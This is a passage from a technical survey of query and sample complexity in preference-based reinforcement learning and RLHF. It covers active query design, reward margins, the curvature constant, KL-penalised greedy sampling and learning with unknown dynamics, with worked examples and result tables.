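A learner that has to order every pair cannot skip the close calls, but it can stop asking about the others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, a newer version of the paper discussed earlier, work out how to divide the queries. Let w(x) be the share of queries with difference vector x, and let F(w) = Σₓ w(x) σ′(⟨θ⋆, x⟩) xxᵀ be the average Fisher information. The best shares minimise the largest value of

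xᵀF(w)⁻¹x / ⟨θ⋆, x⟩²

over all the pairs. A G-optimal design uses only the numerator, without the slopes. Dividing by the squared reward difference means that a pair with a difference of 1 may have a standard error ten times that of a pair with a difference of 0.1.

If ρ⋆ is the minimum, then by the normal approximation 3.84ρ⋆ answers put every difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the running example ρ⋆ is about 30, which gives 117 answers, slightly fewer than the 128 needed by the G-optimal split. The reduction is much larger in problems like the 100 situations, where d separate weights all equal 1 except for one small weight s. Zhao and Jun show that a rule that chooses pairs by uncertainty alone then needs on the order of d/s² answers, while one that also uses the margin needs d + 1/s², up to logarithmic factors.

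The ideal shares depend on θ⋆, so the learner has to approach them in stages:

1. Ask a first batch from a G-optimal design and estimate the weights.
2. Compute the best shares for the pairs whose order is still open, using the current estimate, and ask enough queries to reach the current precision.
3. Settle every pair whose estimated difference exceeds that precision. Halve the precision and return to step 2 until no pair is open.
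4. Ask all the queries from steps 2 and 3 again, and fit the final weights to the new answers.

The last step, which looks wasteful, is there because the confidence interval requires queries that do not depend on the answers used in the fit.

With high probability, the method orders every pair correctly after on the order of ρ⋆ + κd² answers, times logarithmic factors. As the margin shrinks, only ρ⋆ and a logarithm grow, but the κd² term is still substantial. For 100 pairs with d = 15, reward differences up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the first batch alone takes more than six million answers, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in a simulation of that size.

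Their lower bound applies to every method, adaptive or not, that orders all pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ in every problem. Such a method must be able to rule out any weights that would reverse a pair. For a given division of the queries, the weights hardest to rule out are those that reverse the pair with the largest ratio above. Bounding the divergence of each answer by (a − b)²/8, as in the hypercube argument, gives an expected number of at least

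(8/κ) ρ⋆ log(1/(2.4δ)).

In the running example with δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 80, so no adaptive method can improve much on 117. For large reward differences, the factor κ leaves a wide gap between the bounds. ρ⋆ can also overstate the number of queries needed, because the size of a large difference is hard to estimate even when its sign is easy to find. For a single pair whose rewards differ by 10, ρ⋆ is about 220, yet five unanimous answers are enough to settle the order, since they would occur with probability at most 1/32 if the other trajectory were better.

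Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which always asks about the pair with the largest value of

(confidence width) − |estimated reward difference|.

This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, fitting a linear reward to the features of a frozen language model. They asked 50 queries at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule ordered held-out pairs more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice and Das and colleagues' APO. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the answers, although their formula for it calculates the slopes from the current estimate,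 which depends on the answers.

In a second test, each learned reward was used to choose the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models evaluated the choices. The results favoured the new rule over all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was small.

### Margin and connectivity in fixed data

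A learner with fixed data cannot choose to query the pairs with nearly equal rewards, so how many pairs it orders correctly depends on how many such pairs there are and how well the data cover them. Pukdee and colleagues separate these two effects. An error in an estimated reward difference can reverse a pair only if it is at least as large as the true difference. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs in the right order is therefore at least the share with a true difference of k or more, minus the share with an error of k or more. By Markov's inequality, the second share is at most the mean squared error divided by k².

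Coverage matters through its effect on the mean squared error, which they bound by K/λ up to a constant. K grows with the size of the reward class and typically shrinks as 1/√n. The connectivity λ is the smallest ratio, over rewards in the class, of how strongly two rewards disagree on the training pairs to how strongly they disagree on test responses. For linear rewards, it is the smallest value of uᵀΣu / uᵀCu, where Σ is the average outer product of the training pairs and C is the covariance of the test features. If every training pair in the running example compares (1,1) with (0,1), the connectivity is zero. Connectivity is a stricter requirement than the coverage coefficient of a pessimistic learner, which only requires the data to cover one target policy.

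Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

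They attribute SHP's lead over the first two datasets to connectivity, and UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. Four datasets are weak evidence for two influences. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test set, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity.

Their simulations isolate the effects better. Spacing the true scores evenly while keeping their order raised accuracy most when data were scarce. Choosing training pairs for high connectivity helped when the margins were large, but not when they were much smaller than the estimation error.

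### The case for asking about near-ties

Large margins help in the pairs that a learner has to order, but Drago and colleagues conclude that they hurt in the pairs it asks about. Their learner again swaps single state-action pairs to recover the whole table of rewards. With Bradley–Terry answers, SA − 1 queries per step are enough if the learner repeats them. It can arrange the state-action pairs in a chain, compare each with the next, convert the observed answer frequencies into reward differences and add these up.

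The index V of such a set is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its queries, where p is the probability that the first trajectory wins. It cannot exceed 1/4. For a known chain and a moderate range of rewards, Drago and colleagues prove that on the order of

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

answers are enough, up to logarithms. The index appears because a small error in p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward difference. The proof then uses the largest possible variance for each answer, which costs a second factor of 1/V. By the normal approximation, about S²A²H/(ε²V) answers would do, apart from logarithms.

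The chain with the highest index puts the rewards in increasing order, so that the learner compares near neighbours. It does not know this order, so it searches:

1. Ask every remaining query once and update a confidence interval for its p(1 − p).
2. Find the connected set of SA − 1 queries with the highest guaranteed index.
3. Drop any query that could not belong to a better set, even on the most favourable estimates.
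4. Stop when the best possible index is within a factor 1 + λ of the guaranteed one (λ is now a tolerance), or when only one set remains.

With λ of order ε/(SA), the search and the final estimation together take the same order of answers as if the learner had known the best chain from the start. In practice, a fine search can waste labels. In simulated environments with nine state-action pairs and rewards up to 5, the search took an average of 191,250 rounds at λ = 0.1 and 4,560 at λ = 1, but the average index at the first step was 0.138 in both cases.

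Drago and colleagues conclude that a learner should compare trajectories that are as similar as possible. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. But the index doesn't account for how errors add up when the learner compares each reward only with its neighbours. Suppose 40 rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the learner divides N answers equally among 39 queries. If it compares neighbouring rewards, the index is almost 1/4, and the estimated difference between the highest and lowest rewards has a variance of about 6,100/N. If it compares every reward with the lowest one instead, the index falls to 0.20, but no estimated difference has a variance above about 400/N.

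### When a larger contrast is better

The preference for near-ties also depends on the fact that all these queries have difference vectors of the same length. A problem with one unknown weight θ makes this clear. If two trajectories differ by z in the only feature, the Fisher information of the answer is

I(z) = z²σ′(zθ).

For fixed z, the information is largest when the reward difference zθ is zero, as Drago and colleagues say. When the learner can choose z, a near-tie gives little information because the factor z² is close to zero. With θ = 1, the information peaks near z = 2.4.

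| Contrast z | Probability of the likelier answer | Information | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 | 40,100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 228 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.17 | 602 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

For other weights, the peak is at zθ of about 2.4, so the most informative answer is always about 92% predictable. If no available contrast is that large, the largest one is the most informative. A learner that knows the dynamics can often enlarge the contrast by repeating a choice. In the running example, it took about 100 direct answers to find the sign of the second weight, 0.4. If that choice came up six times in an episode, the learner could compare taking action 1 every time with never taking it. The reward difference would then be 2.4, and about 9 answers would be enough.

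With several weights, a query can be a near-tie and still have a large contrast. If both choices came up ten times, the learner could compare a trajectory with four more 1s at the first choice against one with ten more 1s at the second. The rewards are equal, since 4 × 1 = 10 × 0.4, but the difference vector (4, −10) is long, so the answer is very informative about the ratio of the weights. The learner can't infer the overall scale of the reward from exact ties, but the best policy and the order of the pairs don't depend on that scale. The learner needs a rough estimate of the weights before it can find such balanced pairs.

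Choosing pairs only by how close they are to a tie can work poorly, as Zhao and Jun's simulation shows. Sixty of their 100 pairs had difference vectors of length 1 and reward differences above 0.6. The other 40 had length 0.15 and differences below 0.1, so an answer about one of them carried at most about a thirtieth as much information as an answer about one of the 60. Uncertainty sampling, which favors near-ties, used most of its queries on these 40 pairs and left many easy pairs with wide confidence intervals. After both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, it had settled the fewest pairs of all the methods, and a practical version of the margin-weighted design had settled the most.

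## The cost of large reward differences

Once the reward difference between two trajectories exceeds about 2.4, increasing it further makes the answer less informative. The upper bounds reflect this through the curvature constant κ, which is roughly e^R, where R is the largest possible reward difference.

| Largest reward difference R | κ | κ² | How often the labeller picks the worse trajectory at that difference |
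|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | (equally good) |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 | 1 in 149 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 1 in 22,000 |

FREEHAND's query count for fixed data contains κ², and the sharper bounds for linear rewards contain κ.

Total reward can grow with the length of an episode. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, R can be as large as H, in which case every extra step multiplies κ by about 2.7, and κ is about 485 million at 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues warn that their bound may grow exponentially with the horizon when most steps carry a reward. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their unit. A difference of 1 means that the better trajectory is preferred 73% of the time, so dividing all rewards by H without changing the logistic function describes a different, much noisier labeller.

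### What comes from the analysis

κ enters the proofs when they divide an error in a predicted probability by the smallest possible slope to get an error in reward. Near a tie, an error of 0.001 in the probability is an error of only 0.004 in the reward difference, but at a difference of 5 it is about 0.15. The proofs assume the worst case for every query, whatever its actual reward difference.

A bound that covers all pairs can be far too pessimistic. With ten binary choices in a row, each with its own weight between 0 and 1, two action sequences can differ by 10 in total reward, so such a bound has κ ≈ 22,000. If each query instead compares two sequences that differ at only one step, no reward difference in the data exceeds 1. The maximum-likelihood proof uses the slopes only at the queried pairs, so it works with κ ≈ 5.1. These queries cover pairs that differ at many steps less well, with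 a largest normalised variance of 100 instead of the optimal 10. The query count guaranteed for finitely many policies still falls by a factor of about 430.

Bounding the rewards by the lengths of vectors also loosens the bound. In the grid world with d = 400, suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts five steps, so R = 5. The weight vector can have length 20, and the feature vector can have length 5 if the agent keeps repeating one action in one cell. Zhan and colleagues compare their factor, e^(2R), with the factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound, whose exponent is four times the product of the two lengths. In this example, the factors are e^10 and e^400.

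### What comes from the data

Better analysis cannot help if the answers contain almost no information. Suppose two trajectories have rewards 9 and 10, and the data compare each of them only with a third trajectory of reward 0. The third wins about once in 8,100 answers against the first and once in 22,000 against the second. By the normal approximation, showing at 95% confidence which of the first two is better takes about 230,000 answers, split equally between the two comparisons, while comparing them directly takes about 20.

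With random transitions, the learner may have no such direct comparison. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the learner chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The learner doesn't know whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, and the wrong action yields 0.5 less reward on average than the right one. The only useful queries compare the prize with one of the other outcomes, and each answer adds at most 0.000073 to the divergence between the two cases. By Pinsker's inequality, any learner that asks 6,800 queries or fewer picks the wrong action at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two cases. If the loss is 20 and the prize is worth 19 or 21, the same holds up to 150 million queries. These bounds apply even when the learner knows the dynamics and chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the number of queries needed sometimes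 has to grow exponentially with the reward differences.

### Comparing against a policy that keeps improving

An agent that can choose its outcomes directly can avoid comparisons that one side is almost certain to win. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study a language model that gives one response to each prompt. They point out that several earlier methods compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed policy, such as the initial one. Once the current policy is clearly better, its responses win almost every comparison, and the preferences no longer show how to improve it.

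Their remedy has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop, POPO, keeps one comparison policy fixed and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the comparison policy, and ask which is better.
2. Choose the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of all the answers plus a bonus. The bonus is a multiple of the probability, under that reward, that the resulting policy beats the comparison policy.
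3. Make the policy that is best for this reward, with a small penalty for leaving the initial policy, the new current policy.

POPO returns one of its policies at random. The outer loop, SE-POPO, runs POPO about R times. The first run uses the initial policy as the comparison policy, and each later run uses the previous run's output.

POPO brings the policy's win rate against the comparison policy close to the best achievable. With M candidate rewards, the average shortfall after T queries is of order √(d log(M/δ)/T), up to logarithms and the effect of the penalty. This bound has no κ because it concerns probabilities, not rewards.

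A numerical example shows why repeating the loop works. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the initial policy's responses have reward 0, and each run of POPO finds a response whose win rate is within 0.01 of the best response's. The first run may return a response with a reward of only 4.6, since that beats the initial policy's responses 99% of the time. If each run's response becomes the next run's opponent, the second run must reach a reward of about 8.8 and the third about 9.95. To guarantee 9.95 while still comparing against the initial policy's responses, the learner would have to know win rates to within 0.000003.

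The proof rests on a lemma that connects win rates with rewards. Let y⋆ be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the comparison response. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R [ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

When y′ is far below y⋆, a response that wins nearly as often as y⋆ must be at least a constant amount better than y′. Chen and colleagues count an improvement of 1 per run. After about R runs the comparison policy is therefore within 1 of the best response, except on a fraction of prompts of order R²√(d log(M/δ)/T). Those prompts can cost up to R each, so the final shortfall is of order R³√(d log(M/δ)/T). Solving for T and multiplying by the number of runs gives a total of order

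dR⁷ log(M/δ) / ε²

queries, up to logarithms. Earlier authors had suspected that an exponential factor was unavoidable in this setting. The seventh power is still large. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than κ² once R exceeds about 7, but smaller than κ only once R exceeds about 22.

The guarantee requires that the list of candidate rewards contain the true one and that the best policy not be too far from the initial policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof compares the learner with the best response to each prompt, which is the right standard for whole trajectories when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, however, no policy can always produce the best trajectory, and the guarantee can fail, as the gamble above shows.

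A more restrictive assumption is that the *probability* of each answer, not the reward, is linear in d known features. A linear reward in the Bradley–Terry model doesn't satisfy this. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a coefficient that compares new errors in predicted probabilities with errors on earlier pairs. For linear rewards, however, a probability error can be as large as 1/4 of the reward error or as small as 1/κ of it, so the standard argument bounds the coefficient only by about κ²d/16, which brings back the exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that assumes a linear reward, also has the exponential factor because its confidence width is proportional to κ. Neither proof gives a bound for linear rewards that is polynomial in both d and R.

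For a short list of K trajectories, a designed batch of queries can avoid the dependence on κ as well. The learner asks about every pair and picks the trajectory whose lowest observed win rate is highest. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38 log(K²/δ)/ε² answers per pair are enough for any ε up to 1, whatever the reward range. However, the list can easily become too long for this method, since 20 binary choices already give about a million trajectories.

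Chen and colleagues tested the idea on an eight-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model as the labeller. They trained one model by comparing pairs of its own responses, and another by comparing its responses with the starting model's. After two rounds of training, the two beat the starting model about equally often (87.0% and 86.8% of the time), but the first had a higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09), as the theory suggests. The evidence for the full method is weaker. Its final win rate on new prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. The tested version also updated the comparison policy along with the current one instead of holding it fixed for long periods.

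### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Another way to keep reward differences small is to ask about single actions. Zhan and colleagues consider queries that show the labeller a state at step h and two possible actions, a and a′. The labeller prefers a with probability

σ(Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, a′)),

where Q⋆(s, a) is the expected total reward from that step on if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. The difference equals the difference between the two actions' advantages. An action's advantage is its Q⋆ minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is never positive.

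If no advantage is below −b, κ_A, the curvature constant for differences up to b, replaces κ in the bound. (The safe range is 2b if the candidate functions can take both signs.) In the problem with a separate binary choice at each of 20 steps and weights between 0 and 1, a wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1, so κ_A is about 5, while κ is 485 million. This improvement disappears if one mistake can prevent the agent from getting any later reward, because b is then as large as the total reward.

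The algorithm fits an advantage function for each step by maximum likelihood, then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. It uses neither pessimism nor planning. Its guarantee needs a soft-margin condition, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than another. The condition requires constants g₀ and ν such that, for every action and every g > 0, the optimal policy has probability at most (g/g₀)^ν of reaching a state where the gap between that action and the best one is strictly between 0 and g. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and g₀, for example, ν = 1.

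Rearranging the theorem gives a number of comparisons per step of order

κ_A² C_act log(HN/δ) · (HA/ε)^(1 + 2/ν) / g₀²,

up to constants that depend on ν. N is the bracketing number of the class of advantage functions. C_act measures how well the data cover the states that the optimal policy visits, and in those states its actions compared with random ones. With ν = 1 the count grows as 1/ε³, with ν = 2 as 1/ε², and with a hard margin, where no gap is smaller than g₀, as 1/ε.

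In the gamble with a win worth 9 or 11, the two actions' expected rewards differ by only 0.5, so a labeller who compares the actions gives informative answers, and about 65 of them are enough to identify the better action with 95% confidence. But comparing actions requires a much stronger assumption about the labeller, who has to know the odds and weigh the outcomes correctly. In longer tasks, the labeller also has to work out what an optimal agent would do afterwards. If people instead judge the immediate reward, or what the current agent would do next, the algorithm learns the wrong function, and more answers won't correct it. The learned advantages also depend on the transition probabilities, so an agent can't simply reuse them if the environment changes.

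In a known, deterministic environment, the earlier method of working backwards from the last step gives much of the benefit without this assumption. The reward difference in each query equals the difference in advantage, apart from errors made at later steps. The labeller only has to judge what is shown.

### Greedy sampling with a penalty

Some recent bounds seem to avoid any dependence on large reward differences, but they contain a factor that is exponential in another quantity. They apply to a learner that maximises expected reward minus a penalty of 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, so a large η means a weak penalty. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(ηr), where r is the response's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

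Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that uses this formula with its current estimate of r. It draws one response from the resulting policy and the other from the reference policy, with no bonus for uncertainty. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy of this form gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The learner therefore never completely stops trying any response, and its regret on the penalised objective grows only as log T, although the bound includes a factor that they summarise as e^η.

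*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) traces the full dependence in that proof and finds larger exponents. It also removes the eluder dimension from the bound, but an exponential factor remains because the data come from earlier policies. Any two policies of the form above can differ by a factor of e^(2η) in how often they choose a response, so an average error that is small under one policy can be e^(2η) times larger under the other. Both papers also cover general preferences, which may be cyclic and need not come from a reward.

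| Bound | Bradley–Terry answers | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, regret, as traced later | ηe^(2η) | ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) |
| Wu and colleagues, number of comparisons in fixed data | ηe^(2η) | ηe^(2η) + η³e^(8η) |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy, without eluder dimension | ηe^(2η) | ηe^(3η) |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy, with eluder dimension | – | ηe^η |
| Wang and colleagues, with a bonus for uncertainty | η | η |

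With the bonus, regret is at most of order ηD or √(DT), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the eluder dimension. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, which used numerical rewards instead of preferences, greedy sampling had lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and sampling with the bonus had lower regret when the penalty was very weak. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for greedy sampling that is only linear in η. The proof assumes instead that the available responses cover every feature direction, and it still requires a lower bound on the slope of the function that gives the answer probabilities.

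All of these bounds would grow with the reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so κ is at most about 5.1. If rewards ranged from 0 to R, the exponents would contain ηR instead of η, and κ could no longer be treated as a small constant.

The lower bound of order d²/ε² for finding an ε-optimal policy concerns reward without a penalty, so the logarithmic regret doesn't contradict it either. With A responses and a uniform reference policy, the best penalised policy can fall short of the best reward by up to log(A)/η. Guaranteeing that this shortfall is at most ε therefore requires η of about log(A)/ε. For four responses and ε = 0.1, η is about 14 and e^(2η) is about a trillion.

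## What changes when the dynamics must be learned

Most of the bounds so far rely on the learner knowing φ(π), the expected features of any policy π. If it has to estimate the transition probabilities, it only has a prediction φ̂(π). Suppose it returns the policy π̂ that looks best under its estimated weights and its estimated model. By the same argument as with known dynamics, its shortfall is at most

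⟨θ⋆ − θ̂, φ̂(π⋆) − φ̂(π̂)⟩ + ⟨θ⋆, φ(π⋆) − φ̂(π⋆)⟩ − ⟨θ⋆, φ(π̂) − φ̂(π̂)⟩.

Labels reduce the error in the weights, θ⋆ − θ̂, but only observed transitions reduce the errors in predicted features, φ − φ̂, because labels carry no information about what happens after an action. If total rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and the model's distribution over initial states and over next states at each step has an average absolute error of at most ε′, then a policy's value under the model differs from its true value by at most Hr_max ε′/2.

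Learning the dynamics therefore takes extra trajectories but need not take extra labels. Whether it does depends on the algorithm.

### Algorithms that ask about every pair they run

Pacchiano and colleagues adapt their algorithm, which keeps every policy that might be best, by counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state. Every state-action pair gets a bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of this count. The bonus of a policy is the expected sum of these bonuses along a trajectory in the estimated model. The learner adds this bonus to its uncertainty about the reward, both when it drops policies and when it chooses which two to run. Its regret is of order

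κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)S√(AdT),

up to logarithms. Only κd√T was there when the dynamics were known. (The abstract gives a smaller rate, in which the H² term lacks the factor √(SA).)

Since the learner makes one query per round, the extra regret means extra queries. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* converts the bound into (κ²d² + S²Ad)/ε² queries, leaving out the horizon. If the features are visit counts, so that d = SA, not knowing the dynamics multiplies the number of queries by 1 + S/κ². In the grid world with 100 cells and four moves, and with total rewards between 0 and 1, the number rises from about 4 million/ε² to 20 million/ε². If total rewards have a range of 5 instead, κ² is 22,600 and not knowing the dynamics barely increases the number of queries.

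Many of these labels come from rounds that the learner needs mainly for exploration. With 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the bonus for a state-action pair stays at its maximum until the learner has tried the pair about 500 times. Each round has 40 steps, so even if the learner tried all pairs equally often, it would need about 5,000 rounds to bring all 400 bonuses below the maximum, and the labeller would answer a question in each round.

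For fixed data, Zhan and colleagues extend FREEHAND in the same spirit. The learner fits a transition model by maximum likelihood, keeps every model that explains the observed transitions nearly as well, and plans for the worst combination of reward and dynamics. Its shortfall relative to the target policy is at most

√(c C²κ² log(N_r/δ) / n) + Hr_max √(c C_P² log(HN_P/δ) / n),

where N_r and N_P are the bracketing numbers of the reward and transition classes. The coefficient C_P compares a candidate transition model's average error where the target policy goes with its root-mean-square error on the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C_P² is at most the largest per-step ratio between how often the target and the data take an action in a state. The transitions therefore never need per-trajectory coverage, even if the reward does.

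The transition term can still be much larger than the reward term. The grid world has 400 reward weights but 40,000 transition probabilities at each step. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and equal coverage coefficients, reducing the transition term to a given size takes roughly 1,500 times as many trajectories as reducing the reward term to that size, ignoring constants and logarithms. In FREEHAND's bound, n counts labelled pairs, but the transition model uses only the trajectories, so a learner with many unlabelled trajectories could shrink the transition term without more preference queries.

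Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, allow infinitely many features. In a kernel model, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, and a number β > 1 describes how quickly the features lose importance. Their learner, PROSTO, makes one query per episode, and its regret over K episodes grows as

K^(1 − (β−1)²/(2β(β+1))),

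multiplied by κ and powers of H. This was the first proof that preferences alone are enough for sublinear regret with every Matérn kernel, a standard family for modelling smooth functions. The rate can be very slow, though. Halving the average regret takes about 13 times as many episodes if β = 5 and 4,096 times as many if β = 2, compared with four times as many for a finite number of linear features.

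Much of the difficulty comes from the unknown transitions. The learner estimates the value of each step from its own estimate for the next step, so its confidence bounds must hold for a whole class of value functions, which becomes more complex as episodes accumulate. A learner that knew the dynamics could calculate the expected value of the next step directly. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

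### Learning the dynamics before asking

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates exploration from labelling. Its algorithm, REGIME, has five steps:

1. **Learn the dynamics.** Explore without labels until the model's average error is at most ε′ under every policy.
2. **Choose pairs of policies.** Find the two policies whose predicted features differ most in the norm of the inverse information matrix, add the outer product of their difference to the matrix, and repeat N times.
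3. **Run them.** Run each pair once in the real environment and keep the two trajectories.
4. **Ask.** Send all N pairs to the labellers together.
5. **Fit and plan.** Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood and find the best policy in the learned model.

This is a designed batch based on a learned model. Nothing before step 4 depends on the reward, so the same trajectories can be reused for labellers with different preferences.

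If d counts the weights of all steps together, and the features and weights of a single step have length at most 1, REGIME needs on the order of

H³κ²d² log(1/δ) / ε²

labels, up to logarithmic factors. The numbers of states and actions don't appear, nor does any other measure of how complicated the transitions are. The total number of trajectory pairs is still (κ²d² + S²Ad)/ε² without the horizon, as for Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm. In the grid world, REGIME would run about 20 million/ε² pairs and ask about only 4 million/ε² of them.

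The guarantee does require a very accurate model, with ε′ at most

ε / (6H²√(d log N)).

With separate weights for each of 20 steps, the grid world has d = 8,000, and ε′ must be less than a millionth of ε. The factor √(d log N) arises because the learner chooses pairs by their predicted features but fits the weights to the trajectories it observes. A small prediction error, repeated over N pairs, can make the data look more informative than they are.

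When there are too many states to model one by one, the learner can estimate φ(π) directly. Each expected feature is the value of π when the reward is set equal to that feature, so standard policy evaluation methods apply. If the transition probabilities are linear in the same known features as the reward, the number of trajectories needed is polynomial in d and H and doesn't depend on the number of states. The label bound is the same as before.

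### Turning comparisons into rewards

A learner can also leave exploration to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between such an algorithm and the labeller. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all the still-plausible reward functions give roughly the same difference in reward between τ and a fixed trajectory τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without a query. Otherwise the labeller compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface estimates the difference by applying the inverse of the logistic function to the fraction of comparisons in which τ was preferred. It then discards the reward functions that fit this estimate badly.

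Wang and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the number of interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for the number of answers from people. The sample complexity is the same as if the algorithm had received true rewards. The query complexity is of order κ²D²/g², up to logarithms, where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate.

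A method that needs no extra interaction with the environment can still need many labels. In an environment with a table of rewards, where the labeller compares single state-action pairs, the method needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² queries. For the grid world with 20 steps, that is 3.2 million/ε² episodes and 64 million κ²/ε² queries. A simpler scheme reduces the number of queries here by a factor of SA = 400. The labeller compares every state-action pair with one fixed pair about κ²H²/ε² times, up to a logarithmic factor, which is enough to estimate all the rewards accurately. The interface needs more queries because it also has to work when it infers the reward of one trajectory from answers about others, where small errors can add up.

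With comparisons of whole trajectories, the query bound becomes κ²D³/ε². Wang and colleagues build the preferences into the exploration algorithm, which reduces the bound to κ²H²D log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. But this algorithm makes a query in every round, so its query count also includes a term for learning the transitions.

### Fixed transition data, chosen queries

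Sometimes exploration is impossible but an expert can still answer questions, as when a hospital has records of past treatments and doctors willing to compare outcomes. Pace and colleagues designed Sim-OPRL for this situation. It lists the policies that would be best under some plausible reward, using a cautious version of its learned dynamics model that avoids situations the data cover poorly. It then picks the two policies whose trajectories differ in value by amounts that vary most across the plausible rewards, simulates one trajectory from each, and asks the expert which is better.

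Let ε_T be the part of the shortfall that comes from the transition data. It has the same form as FREEHAND's transition term, but it shrinks with the number of recorded transitions, not with the number of labels. With the missing factor of d restored, Sim-OPRL's bound gives a label count of order

κ²d² / (ε − ε_T)².

Under this formula, a less accurate model requires more labels. If ε = 0.1, an ε_T of 0.05 requires 4 times as many labels as known dynamics, and an ε_T of 0.09 requires 100 times as many. Once ε_T reaches ε, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of labels.

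If the pairs instead come from the records, the transition term is unchanged, but the reward term contains a coverage coefficient, which can be very large. Pace and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated environments. The table shows how many queries each approach needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale.

| Environment | Random pairs from the data | Most uncertain pairs from the data | Simulated pairs | Pairs run in the real environment |
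|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The learner in the last column also starts without knowing the dynamics, but it can correct its model as it goes, so it needed up to two thirds fewer labels than Sim-OPRL. In the Star MDP, a small purpose-built environment, Sim-OPRL needed more labels when it had fewer recorded transitions, and it did worse when it ignored its uncertainty about the dynamics.

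Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, also query only pairs from the data but choose them differently. They fit several reward functions to the answers so far and learn a value function for each from the recorded transitions. They then query the pair of segments for which two of these value functions disagree most about the difference in value. This avoids queries about reward disagreements that have little effect on future value. When planning, they also reduce the weight of future rewards wherever the value estimates vary a lot.

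With ten queries per task, OPRIDE scored an average of 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, compared with 57.0 for the next best method. (65.3 is the paper's stated average, but the ten scores in its table average 67.3.) On six maze tasks, the scores were 56.8 and 52.8. The choice of queries seems to explain much of the advantage. In a separate test on seven robot-arm tasks, which used the same planning method for every type of query, OPRIDE's queries led to an average score of 83, compared with 58 for random queries and 57 for queries on which the reward functions disagreed.

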